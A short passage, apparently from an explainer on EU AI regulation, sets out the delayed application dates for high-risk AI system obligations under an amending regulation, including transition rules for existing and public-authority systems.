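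These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification. For AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, they apply from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.
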